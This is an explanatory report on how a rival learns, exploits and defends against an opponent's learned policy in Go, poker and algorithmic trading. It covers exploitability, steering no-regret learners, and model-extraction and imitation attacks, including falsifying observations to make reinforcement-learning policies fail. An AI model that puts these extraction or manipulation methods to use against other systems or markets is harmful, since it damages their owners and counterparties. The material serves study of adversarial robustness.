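# Knowing an opponent's learned policy: how it is obtained, exploited and defended in games and trading

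## What a policy is and what it means for a rival to know it

A policy is the rule by which a game-playing program or trading algorithm chooses its next action. For every situation the program can meet, the policy gives either a single action or a probability for each possible action. The owner (whoever built or runs the policy) normally wants it to do well against everybody. A rival wants to learn how this one policy behaves and pick actions that work against it, even if the same actions would fail against anyone else.

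One example is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how it picks a move. A neural network takes in the board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program uses these numbers to search through possible continuations, then moves according to the result. Its policy in the full sense is the network and the search together.

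A trading policy can be much simpler. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2023 study by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, gives an example in three lines of code, in which a program sends a buy order if it predicts that a share's price will be higher one second from now. The prediction might come from a trader's rule of thumb (a price that rose more than 1% in the past ten seconds will keep rising) or from a statistical model with a thousand inputs. In both cases, knowing the rule is useful to a rival, because anything that makes the program predict a rise will make it buy.

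### The market a trading policy acts in

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, with the price and size of each. The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. A trader can add an offer to the book and wait (a limit order) or trade immediately against offers already there (a market order).

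Suppose sellers are offering 200 shares at €100.01 and another 500 at €100.02. A market order for 400 shares buys the 200 cheaper ones and another 200 at €100.02. The buyer pays €100.015 on average, and the ask is now a cent higher for the next buyer. When a trader's own orders move the price against them like this, the effect is called price impact. A bigger order takes more of the shares on offer, and other traders who notice it may raise their prices as well.

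Two kinds of trading program recur in this subject. One is a market maker, which continuously quotes a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and earns the spread when both sides trade. It can lose money when the shares it holds fall in value, or when the person on the other side of the trade has information it lacks. Its policy determines where in the order book it places its orders. In one of the AFM's examples, a market maker's program has learned that, in the current state of the book, a buy order at the fifth-best price has contributed most to profitable runs in the past, so it sends that order.

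An execution algorithm carries out a trade that has already been decided on. If a pension fund or its broker has decided to buy a million shares, for example, the algorithm splits the order into small pieces and trades them over time to limit the price impact. One long-established approach aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all trades in a period, weighted by size. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes newer versions that speed up or slow down as market conditions change.

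### How policies are learned, and when they change

Programmers used to write trading policies entirely by hand. Many policies now contain a part that a computer has fitted to past data through supervised learning. The computer works through many past cases, each pairing a state of the market with the price that followed, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that set how much each input counts) until its predictions are close to the actual prices. When the AFM surveyed a sample of Dutch high-frequency trading firms in 2022, it found a machine-learned component in 80% to 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures. The learned part predicted a price, but programmers still wrote the rules for acting on that prediction, which were limited to a few actions such as sending or cancelling an order.

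Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions directly, by trial and error. The program acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward such as a profit or a win; actions that led to high rewards become more likely in similar situations. None of the firms in the AFM's sample used this in 2022, though most thought it promising. Researchers have since trained market makers this way. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) present one that places orders of varying sizes at several prices while controlling its holdings. They tested it in three simulated markets, whose traders act at random, react to the current imbalance between buying and selling volume, or follow a smoothed version of that imbalance. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) used a simulator with bursts of orders and shifting spreads,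 and compared the learned policy with a mathematically derived solution. Simulators make this training easier, but real rivals may behave differently from the simulated traders.

Agents that learn games usually practice through self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. KataGo learned this way. Its search picks the moves in the practice games, and its network then trains to reproduce those choices and predict who won. An advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. However, the opponents are all similar, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that self-play can miss weaknesses that such opponents never exploit.

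After training, owners mostly leave a policy alone. Gleave and colleagues note that the standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Financial regulation also encourages this. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of a February 2026 briefing by the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that firms must test a trading algorithm before they deploy it and again after any material change, which ESMA interprets broadly. In Britain, FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* found that most firms had formal deployment procedures and that many algorithms needed approval from a wide range of departments. These requirements make it likely that a trading policy will change in steps, though each version may not last long. The firms in the Dutch survey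 updated their weights regularly, and the AFM's 2026 report is concerned with self-learning models that keep adjusting while they trade.

A frozen policy gives a rival an advantage. Gleave and colleagues show that when one player's policy is fixed, a two-player game becomes a one-player problem. The fixed policy is then part of the rival's environment, like the dice in a board game, and the rival can train against it with ordinary reinforcement learning for as long as the policy stays the same.

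A fixed policy can still adapt its play to an opponent. The poker program in *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) keeps a running tally of its opponent's betting and changes its play as the tally grows, but its weights stay the same. A rival who knew the whole policy would also know how the program adapts, and could create a misleading betting history to exploit it.

### Equilibrium strategies and best responses

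Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. A player of such a game can follow a pure strategy, which always picks the same action in the same situation, or a mixed strategy, which picks at random with set odds. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices that a player always shows rock can win every round by showing paper. If the player instead randomises, showing rock, paper and scissors with equal odds, knowing those odds doesn't help the opponent, because every reply does equally well on average.

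That even mix is an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures the game's value against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy completely. The value is the average result when both sides play as well as possible. A rival gains nothing by learning such a policy, so knowing an opponent's policy is not always decisive.

An equilibrium policy is hard to find in a large game. Caen and colleagues used a poker game with six cards and 936 distinguishable situations, small enough for a computer to calculate near-equilibrium odds for all of them. Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible states. Wang and colleagues assume that any Go program must have weak spots, since nobody can compute optimal play, but they expect those spots to be hard to find because self-play will already have removed the easy ones.

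An equilibrium strategy is also a cautious one. Against a player who always shows rock, the even mix only breaks even. The best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given policy, is to show paper every time. Caen and colleagues stress that a best response can do very badly if the rival has misjudged the opponent. For example, a rival who always shows paper loses every round once the opponent switches to scissors.

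In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one move and loses to another, so none is strongest. The same circularity can occur in games where people expect a clear ranking, which is how KataGo could lose to a policy that human amateurs beat. An owner who has measured only a policy's overall strength therefore knows little about how well it resists a rival who has prepared specifically for it.

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy provides in a two-player zero-sum game does not carry over to markets, which have many participants and where a trade can benefit both sides. For example, a pension fund gets the shares it wants today, and the market maker earns the spread for supplying them. A trader can always avoid losses by staying out of the market, but a fund that has to invest its members' contributions does not have that option.

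### Four degrees of knowledge

A rival with full knowledge has the policy's weights or code, and so can run the policy, copy it and examine its internal calculations. Anyone can do this with KataGo, because its developers publish the program and the network versions from its entire training history. A rival would normally need a leak to do the same with a private trading firm's algorithm.

Gray-box access means that the rival can run the policy on any input it chooses and see the output, but cannot see the weights. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a later study of attacks on KataGo, notes that such an attacker cannot take gradients through the network, that is, use calculus on its weights to find which small change in the input would alter the output most. Wang and colleagues observe that an attacker has gray-box access whenever they can run a copy of the program, including a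 commercial one. The same would hold for a trading algorithm that an outside vendor sells to several firms. How much gray-box access reveals about the policy varies. Wang and colleagues could read KataGo's probabilities for every move, whereas the attackers in earlier work by Gleave and colleagues saw only the actions their opponent took and would have needed many repetitions to estimate the probabilities behind them.

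Many rivals cannot run the policy and have only records of its behaviour. In poker, these are the hands already played. The program built by Caen and colleagues counts how often its opponent folds (gives up the hand), calls (matches the bet) or raises, with separate counts for different contexts, such as facing a raise. Records cover only the situations that came up, which may not include the one where the policy is weakest. In markets, rivals must also work out who placed the orders. The AFM warned in its 2026 report that this gets easier when a few firms do most of the trading, and that firms can then adapt their strategies to specific counterparties.

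At the least, a rival may know only a few habits, such as that a player calls too often or rarely raises. In trading, a rival can sometimes guess a firm's habits without having observed that firm. The AFM found in 2022 that firms rely on many of the same inputs, such as order book imbalance, the difference between the amounts waiting to be bought and sold. A firm with similar data can use its own models to infer how those inputs are likely to move other firms' predictions.

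How much a rival can gain depends on how flawed the policy is as well as on how much of it the rival can see, so these four degrees do not measure the rival's potential winnings. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent gains nothing from having the complete code of an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows only that a player always shows rock can win every round.

### What knowing the policy leaves out

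Knowing a policy fully does not mean knowing its next action. Suppose a poker policy bluffs with one weak hand in five. A rival who knows this still cannot tell whether a particular bet is a bluff, because the program decides at random whether to bluff each time it holds a weak hand. A rival who could also predict these random choices would have a far greater advantage, and no mixed strategy protects against that.

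Private information also limits what a rival can predict from a policy. Zhang and colleagues contrast Go, where both players see the whole board, with Texas Hold'em poker, where each player holds cards that the other cannot see. In Go, someone who can run the opponent's policy knows the move it will make, or at least the odds of each move. In poker, the policy's action depends on hidden cards, so the rival knows only what the opponent would do with each possible hand. This is still useful, because a rival who knows how the policy bets with strong and weak hands can infer from a bet which hands the opponent probably holds.

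Trading algorithms have private information too. A rival may know exactly how an execution algorithm splits up its orders without knowing that it has a million shares to buy this morning, or that it is running at all. But large orders tend to leave detectable signs, such as steady buying pressure, and once a rival has spotted one, knowing the splitting rule helps it infer what it doesn't know about the order. A rival is also limited in how it can use this knowledge. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker can add to the other algorithm's data by sending orders to an exchange, but cannot change the data it receives about anybody else's orders.

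To judge how exposed a policy is, this report starts with how much the policy would lose to a rival who knew it completely, then considers how a real rival could learn it and how well. Next, it covers counter-strategies, first in games and then in markets, where a rival can lure an algorithm into bad trades or trade ahead of it. The owner's defences come last because their value depends on all of these.

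## Working out what a known policy can lose

In a two-player zero-sum game, there is an exact answer to how much a policy can lose to a rival who knows it. It rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let u(x, y) be the rival's average winnings per round when the rival plays the mixed strategy x and the owner plays y. The theorem states that

max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> u(x, y) = min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> u(x, y) = v

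In the left-hand expression, the rival announces its strategy first, and the owner picks the reply that keeps the rival's winnings lowest. In the middle expression, the owner announces first and the rival picks its best reply. With mixed strategies, announcing first is no disadvantage, provided that the player who does so chooses the best possible mixture. The number v is the value of the game, which each side can secure by playing an equilibrium strategy.

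Most real policies are not the best possible mixture. Exploitability measures how far they fall short, as the amount by which a best response beats the value:

exploitability(y) = max<sub>x</sub> u(x, y) − v

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. A rival who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a fifth of the time, for an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points per round. Always playing scissors would earn 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and always playing rock 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Mixing the three can't beat always playing paper, because a mixture earns a weighted average of these results. The value of the game is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.3.

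A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, while one that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. A mix of 35% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors loses at most 0.03 per round on average, even against a rival who knows it exactly. Disclosing a policy therefore does harm only to the extent that the policy departs from equilibrium.

Match results don't reveal how exploitable a policy is. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a poker program, points out that in rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time only ties on average with playing rock almost every time, even though the first policy has an exploitability of zero and the second is close to the maximum.

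### Measuring exploitability in poker

In a small game, a computer can find the best response exactly. It starts with the last decisions in the game and works backwards. At each decision, it uses the known policy to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the bets so far, and then picks the action with the highest average winnings. Caen and colleagues did this for their six-card poker game. Their test opponents ranged from a slightly passive player, who could lose 0.15 big blinds per hand, to a reckless raiser, who could lose 1.26. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as poker's unit of account.)

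The same calculation is possible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which all bet sizes are fixed, but it is much larger because the game has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, credit much of the progress in limit poker to a 2011 paper by Johanson and colleagues that made it practical to compute exact best responses in that game. Researchers could then measure whether a change to a program brought it closer to equilibrium. By 2015 a program called Cepheus had essentially solved the game, using more than 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage. *DeepStack* reports that Johanson's measurements showed no discernible relationship between a program's match results and its exploitability, which confirms the lesson from rock-paper-scissors.

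In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of chips, and the version in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Nobody can compute an exact best response on that scale. Lisý and Bowling's alternative, local best response, looks only one action ahead. It needs to be able to ask the policy what it would do with any hand, and it works as follows:

1. It starts by treating every two-card hand the opponent could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 such hands in the deck, less those that conflict with cards it can see.
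2. Each time the opponent acts, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the policy would have taken that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it is exact because the policy is known.
3. On its own turn, it calculates the expected winnings from each bet it is considering. It assumes that the opponent will either fold at once or stay in, and that nobody will bet again.
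4. It takes the action with the highest expected winnings, or folds if none is positive.

For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the attacker is considering betting 100. The policy would fold 40% of the time, and the attacker would beat the remaining hands 45% of the time. The bet is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 200 − 0.55 × 100) = 61 chips. If the attacker would win 55% of the time by checking, checking is worth 55 chips, so the attacker bets.

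Lisý and Bowling ran this attack on two older University of Alberta programs, both called Hyperborean, and on Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition. They also ran it on a large program that distinguished every possible hand but planned for only two bet sizes. The table shows the attack's average winnings in big blinds per hand, under different limits on what the attacker could do. "Four actions" means fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything.

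| Program | Fold or call only | Four actions, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 4.04 | 0.62 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 3.85 | 0.57 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot | 0.52 | 4.02 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
| Act1 | 0.41 | 2.60 | 2.43 | 3.30 |
| All hands distinguished | −0.42 | −0.54 | 1.61 | 2.40 |

A program that folded every hand would lose 0.75 big blinds per hand. All four competition programs could lose more than four times as much. Yet less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three entrants in their 2016 matches. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, but Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

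The main cause was that each program treats many similar hands as the same hand. It approximates an equilibrium of this smaller game and then applies that strategy to the real one. Most of the attacker's winnings came from bet sizes that the programs had prepared for, so the grouping of hands must have been the cause. Treating every hand separately removed that weakness but left room for only a few bet sizes, and the attacker won by betting other amounts.

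The table also shows why a failed attack gives no upper bound on exploitability. With only four actions, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to the program that distinguished every hand. But an exact best response using the same four actions won 0.09, and local best response won 2.40 once it could use more bet sizes. Timing also mattered. Against Hyperborean 2013, local best response won 0.62 when it used all 56 bet sizes from the start and 5.06 when it waited until the last two rounds. It tends to bet heavily as soon as it has the edge, when it would often do better to wait and learn more.

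If an attack follows the rules of the game, the policy can lose at least what that attack wins, because a best response would win at least as much. An attack that loses to the policy proves only that the attack was poor, since a better one might still win. The same caution applies to Go, where researchers train an attacker to approximate a best response.

An owner has to consider every possible counter-strategy to get an upper bound on a policy's expected loss. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, do this in small poker games by calculating an exact best response to each complete strategy before their program plays it. If the calculation gives 0.1, the strategy's expected result is at most 0.1 per hand worse than the value of the game, even against an opponent who knows the strategy and has adapted to it. The program can still lose more than that in a single session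 through bad luck.

### When being known helps the owner

Outside zero-sum games, an owner can gain from letting the rival know its policy. In the standard model, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player, the leader, publicly commits to a strategy, and the other then chooses the best reply to it. The example below is a cut-down version of a game in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021). Each cell gives the owner's payoff and then the rival's.

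| | Rival plays Left | Rival plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Owner plays Up | 6, 10 | 8, 2 |
| Owner plays Down | 5, 1 | 7, 9 |

If both players choose at the same time, the owner should play Up, which scores one point more than Down whatever the rival does. The rival can work this out and will play Left, so the owner gets 6. But if the owner can commit to Down and the rival knows it, the rival will switch to Right and the owner will get 7. The owner can do even better by committing to a mixture that plays Up slightly less than half the time. Right is still the rival's best reply, and the owner averages close to 7.5.

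In that last case, the rival's payoff falls from 10 to about 5.5, even though the rival knows the owner's policy and replies to it perfectly. The rival would do better if the owner could not commit.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) note in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the leader's payoff from its best commitment (the Stackelberg value) is never lower than its payoff in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and is often higher. In a zero-sum game the two are equal, since the leader can only gain what the follower loses. Commitment works only if the rival believes it and the owner has chosen it well; an owner who commits to Up in the game above still gets 6. Some traders who announce their orders in advance also count on a favourable response, as a later section explains.

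### Policies that keep learning

A policy that keeps learning has no fixed mixture for a rival to discover, but the rival may know its update rule. One of the oldest such rules is fictitious play, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as counting how often the opponent has made each move and playing the best response to those frequencies. When both players in a zero-sum game do this, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, a result that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) attributes to Robinson in 1951.

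Against a rival who knows the rule, fictitious play can lose every round. For example, a learner playing rock-paper-scissors might pick rock whenever its options are tied. It opens with rock, and the rival plays paper. The learner's best response to a history of one paper is scissors, so the rival plays rock. The best response to one paper and one rock is paper, so the rival plays scissors. The rival has now played each move once, so the learner's options are tied again and the cycle restarts. In the long run the learner plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, so an observer who saw only those frequencies would think it was playing the equilibrium strategy.

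A rival can exploit an opponent's policy without knowing the rules of the game. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) considers a rival who sees the opponent's moves but is never told who won. The games are symmetric, and every move beats at least one other move and loses to at least one other. If the opponent always plays the best response to the rival's previous move, the rival can learn what beats each move by trying each one once and recording the replies. In a game with three moves, the rival then wins every round after the fourth. Fictitious play takes longer to decode, but the rival still wins nearly every round of a long match. The exception is an opponent who always makes the same move, because its play is perfectly predictable but gives no clue about which move would beat it.

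A learner can protect itself much better by randomising and changing the probabilities of its actions gradually. A learner's regret is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. The usual standard is no-regret, which means that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play doesn't meet this standard. In the example above, the learner lost every round but would have broken even by always playing rock.

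The best-known no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. It plays each action with probability proportional to e<sup>ηS</sup>, where S is the total payoff the action would have earned so far. The step size η sets how strongly the learner reacts to past results.

In a zero-sum game, a learner's no-regret property limits what any rival can win. Deng and colleagues prove this by treating the frequencies of the rival's moves over the whole match as one mixed strategy. By the minimax theorem, some fixed action would have held that strategy to the value of the game or less per round. The learner did nearly as well as its best fixed action, so the rival's total can exceed the game's value, summed over all rounds, by at most the learner's regret.

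That still leaves something to win in a finite match. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) illustrate this in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* with a goalkeeper who learns from a kicker's record. Suppose he uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, and the kicker gets one point for a goal and loses one for a save. He starts equally likely to dive either way. After she kicks left, he dives left with a probability of about 55%, so a kick to the right earns her 0.1 points on average. The two kicks cancel out in her record, and he returns to even odds. By alternating sides, she earns about 0.05 points per kick forever, in a game whose value is zero.

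A smaller step size η would reduce these gains, but it would also make the learner slower to abandon bad actions. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that a rival can profit from either weakness. If the learner has bad actions to abandon, it loses an amount proportional to 1/η by learning slowly. It also loses an amount proportional to ηT over T rounds because it lags behind a changing opponent. Balancing the two losses gives a step size of around 1/√T and a total loss that grows with √T.

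Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, proved bounds on how much a rival can win in this way. For a learner with three actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bounds imply a loss of at most about 148 points beyond the game's value over 10,000 rounds, or 0.015 points per round, if the learner uses the best step size. The fixed 50-30-20 mixture from earlier would lose about 3,000 points over the same period to a rival who always played paper. In a zero-sum game, an owner who expects its methods to leak would therefore do far better with a no-regret algorithm than with an uneven fixed policy.

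Errors in the learner's data, such as a goalkeeper's inaccurate scouting reports, don't remove the remaining loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that a rival can still earn an amount on the order of √T when the errors average out to zero, under certain conditions on how the learner responds. However, the rival has to keep changing its play. If the learner's step size shrinks over time, as is common, a rival who sticks to one strategy gains at most a fixed amount, however long the match lasts.

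### Steering a learner outside zero-sum games

When one side's gain isn't the other's loss, a no-regret guarantee does not limit the rival's winnings. A rival who knows the update rule can profit in every round of a long interaction by creating a history that leads the learner into bad decisions.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a seller and a buyer trade one item per round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

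Suppose the buyer's algorithm is mean-based, meaning it rarely picks an action whose total earnings so far are well behind another's. Multiplicative weights and many other common algorithms have this property. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value the item might have. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 for the remaining 600.

Buying during the free period builds up a large credit in the buyer's records. When the item is worth 0.25, the buyer then loses 0.75 on each purchase, and the credit lasts for another 200 rounds. When the item is worth 0.5, the credit lasts until the end. So the seller sells in every round from 601 to 800 and in about half the rounds after that, for a total of 400. With a more elaborate menu of options, the seller could get close to 600, the item's full value to the buyer.

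The seller needs little information to do this. It can set all its prices in advance, and the more elaborate scheme works for any mean-based algorithm and any distribution of values. In this example, the seller can still make 350 even if the buyer defends itself by never bidding more than the item is worth. Braverman and colleagues also point out that the buyer's behaviour is less foolish than it looks, because the buyer cannot know whether the high prices are permanent. They cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing are consistent with no-regret learning, so the problem may affect real markets.

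Deng and colleagues extended this work from auctions to games in general. Under mild assumptions, a rival facing any no-regret learner can earn close to its Stackelberg value per round without announcing anything. It plays its ideal commitment again and again, and the learner works out the best reply. Against a mean-based learner with at least three actions, the rival can sometimes do better than that. This is their example, with the rival's payoff first and 0.01 standing in for a small positive number:

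| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Rival plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy earns the rival more than 0 here. If the rival plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the rival loses 2. If the rival plays Bottom less often than that, it can't earn more than 0, whichever column the learner plays.

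But suppose the rival plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that favours whichever action has the highest total. During the first half, the learner plays Left and the rival earns nothing. The totals are then 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the rival switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within a few rounds. Middle is now the best response and gains a point per round, but its total needs the entire second half to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right almost until the end, and the rival collects nearly 1,000 points.

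The learner has no regret in the usual sense, because no single action would have earned more than zero over the whole match. But it does have swap regret, because Middle would have scored one point more in almost every round in which the learner played Right. A learner has no swap regret if, for each of its actions, no alternative would have done noticeably better in the rounds when it played that action. Standard methods can turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

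A learner with no swap regret limits the rival to the Stackelberg value per round, plus a margin that becomes negligible in a long match. The reason becomes clear when the rounds are grouped by the learner's action. Within each group, the rival's moves average out to some mixture, and the learner's action must have been close to the best reply to it. The rival could therefore have earned about the same payoff by openly committing to that mixture, and no commitment pays more than the Stackelberg value. The cap also applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, because ordinary regret and swap regret are then equivalent. Braverman and colleagues protect the buyer in a similar way, with an improved algorithm that also compares its results with how it would have behaved if the item had been worth less. The seller can do no better against this algorithm than the best fixed price.

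Even under the cap, the rival can earn more than it would in an ordinary equilibrium. In the full version of the game by Vundurthy and colleagues, where the rival's opponent has a third option, the rival earns 6 in equilibrium but 14.17 from the best commitment. If the opponent uses fictitious play, the rival can earn 14.17 by repeating a cycle of one Up and five Downs.

Finding the best way to steer a learner can be very hard. Assos and colleagues proved in 2024 that, unless P = NP (which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve), no efficient method comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result against fictitious play in every game. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proved a stronger result for multiplicative weights: any efficient method must sometimes fall short of the best result by a fixed amount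 per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to a wide range of mean-based learners and showed that randomising doesn't help the rival. The problem is easy in zero-sum games, where the rival can play the best response to the learner's current odds in each round and fall short of the best possible total by no more than the learner's regret.

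These hardness results offer an owner little protection, because they concern worst cases in games that researchers designed to be difficult, and a rival who wants nearly the best possible result in every game. A rival who only wants to profit in one particular game may just need to offer a free period and then charge a high price.

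## How a rival learns a policy from queries or from watching it

The calculations so far assume that the rival already knows the policy, or at least its learning rule. If the owner has published the program, the rival can simply run it. Otherwise, the rival has to estimate the policy by querying it or recording what it does, and the estimate may be wrong in the situations the rival hopes to exploit.

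### Running a published program

A rival can learn how KataGo would reply to a Go position by downloading the program and entering the position. This requires only computing time and introduces no estimation error. Lisý and Bowling's poker attack depended on similar access.

A rival who can run the program on their own computer can often see more than its actions. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trains a simplified copy of a policy from records of the action the original took and its estimated value for every available action. The training penalises the copy for acting differently from the original and for choosing actions that the original rates as worse. Without the estimated values, it would penalise a harmless disagreement between two nearly equal moves as heavily as a blunder. A rival could also compare KataGo's estimated chance of winning with the actual results to find positions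 that KataGo misjudges.

However, the downloaded program may not be the one the rival will face. KataGo's moves depend on how long it searches, so an owner who allows more search or uses a newer network has a different policy. Even so, some Go exploits work on programs the attacker has never run, as the next section explains. A rival who has the program must still find its weaknesses, which in Go means searching an enormous number of positions.

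### Querying a service

If the program runs on somebody else's computer, a rival may still be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. In the usual attack, called model extraction, the rival collects a set of inputs and the program's outputs, trains its own model on these pairs, and tests that model on inputs held back from training.

How closely a rival can copy a policy depends heavily on the number of queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data, gave its simulated attacker 500 queries and scored the copy by how closely its numerical outputs followed the original's. It stresses that such a score means little unless the number of queries is known, and that it applies only to the kind of inputs tested. Attackers can learn more from the same number of queries by choosing them carefully, for example by asking about inputs on which the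 current copy is uncertain. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists several ways to automate this choice, including reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms.

The kind of copy a rival needs also depends on what it wants the copy for. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, distinguish accuracy extraction, where the goal is a copy that performs as well as the original, from fidelity extraction, where the goal is a copy that behaves the same way, including its mistakes. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) tries to achieve the first, using limited access to commercial AI agents to reproduce their task-solving ability on a weaker agent without changing that agent's underlying model. That would suit a competitor who wants to offer the same service, but a rival who wants to beat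 a policy needs fidelity because it hopes to exploit the policy's mistakes.

### Policy extraction as imitation learning

A policy is harder to copy than, say, a program that labels photographs. It often reveals only its actions, not their probabilities, and each action affects which situation comes next. If a copy makes one unusual move, it can reach a situation that never appeared in the rival's data, where it is likely to go wrong again.

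Robotics researchers had already faced this problem in imitation learning, where they trained machines on human demonstrations. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which the copy learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. Chen and colleagues proved that a good enough imitation algorithm is also a policy extraction attack. If the copy's actions are close to the original's in distribution, and the few that differ can't change the total reward by much, the copy has both fidelity and accuracy. The proof assumes that the copy belongs to the same class of policies as the original.

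Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tested how much data an attacker would need. Their targets were three policies for CartPole, a simple task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Each policy was trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm (DQN, A2C or PPO2). The attacker passively recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of the target's behaviour, including the rewards. It trained a copy on these records, then trained it further in a simulator.

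The attacker then looked for tiny changes to the target's observations that would make the copy choose a different action, and tried the same changes on the original. The table shows the average number that succeeded per 500-step episode.

| Recorded steps | DQN target | A2C target | PPO2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |

More data helped a lot here but made little difference to a second attack, in which another program learned when to falsify the target's observations. Even with copies based on 1,000 steps, the targets lost more than 475 of a possible 500 points after about 6 to 11 falsified observations per episode. The second attack could work with a much less accurate copy because Behzadan and Hsu assumed that each falsification would make the target take the action the copy rated worst. In a task with two actions,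 the copy only has to identify the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who can run the policy in its normal environment and see its actions, but doesn't know how the owner trained it. Their attack has two stages:

1. The attacker works out which family of training algorithms the owner used. Chen and colleagues trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each policy. A neural network then learned to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of up to 200 actions.
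2. The attacker trains a copy from the same family by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One network generates behaviour while another tries to tell it apart from the target's. The first network improves until the second can no longer do so reliably.

In CartPole, the classifier identified the right algorithm 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 54% for one algorithm to 99% for another. Accuracy fell to 71.6% when the owner's policy had a different network structure from the attacker's practice policies. The classifier did better in the video game Pong, where a policy has six possible actions, so its choices reveal more.

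When the attacker chose the right family in the first stage, the copy could match the target's full reward, though this sometimes took more than one attempt. In a test with the wrong family, the copy never matched it. Chen and colleagues also measured fidelity by sampling 100 actions from the copy and 100 from the original in the same situations. For a PPO target, the action frequencies differed by less than 0.05 in 97% of situations, on a scale where 0 means identical. A policy trained independently with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the target, so the copy had learned something specific to the target.

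This standard is looser than it may appear. With two actions, a copy can score below 0.05 even if it chooses an action 65% of the time and the original chooses it 50% of the time. That may not matter for balancing a pole, but a poker player who misjudged an opponent's bluffing rate by 15 percentage points could easily choose the wrong reply.

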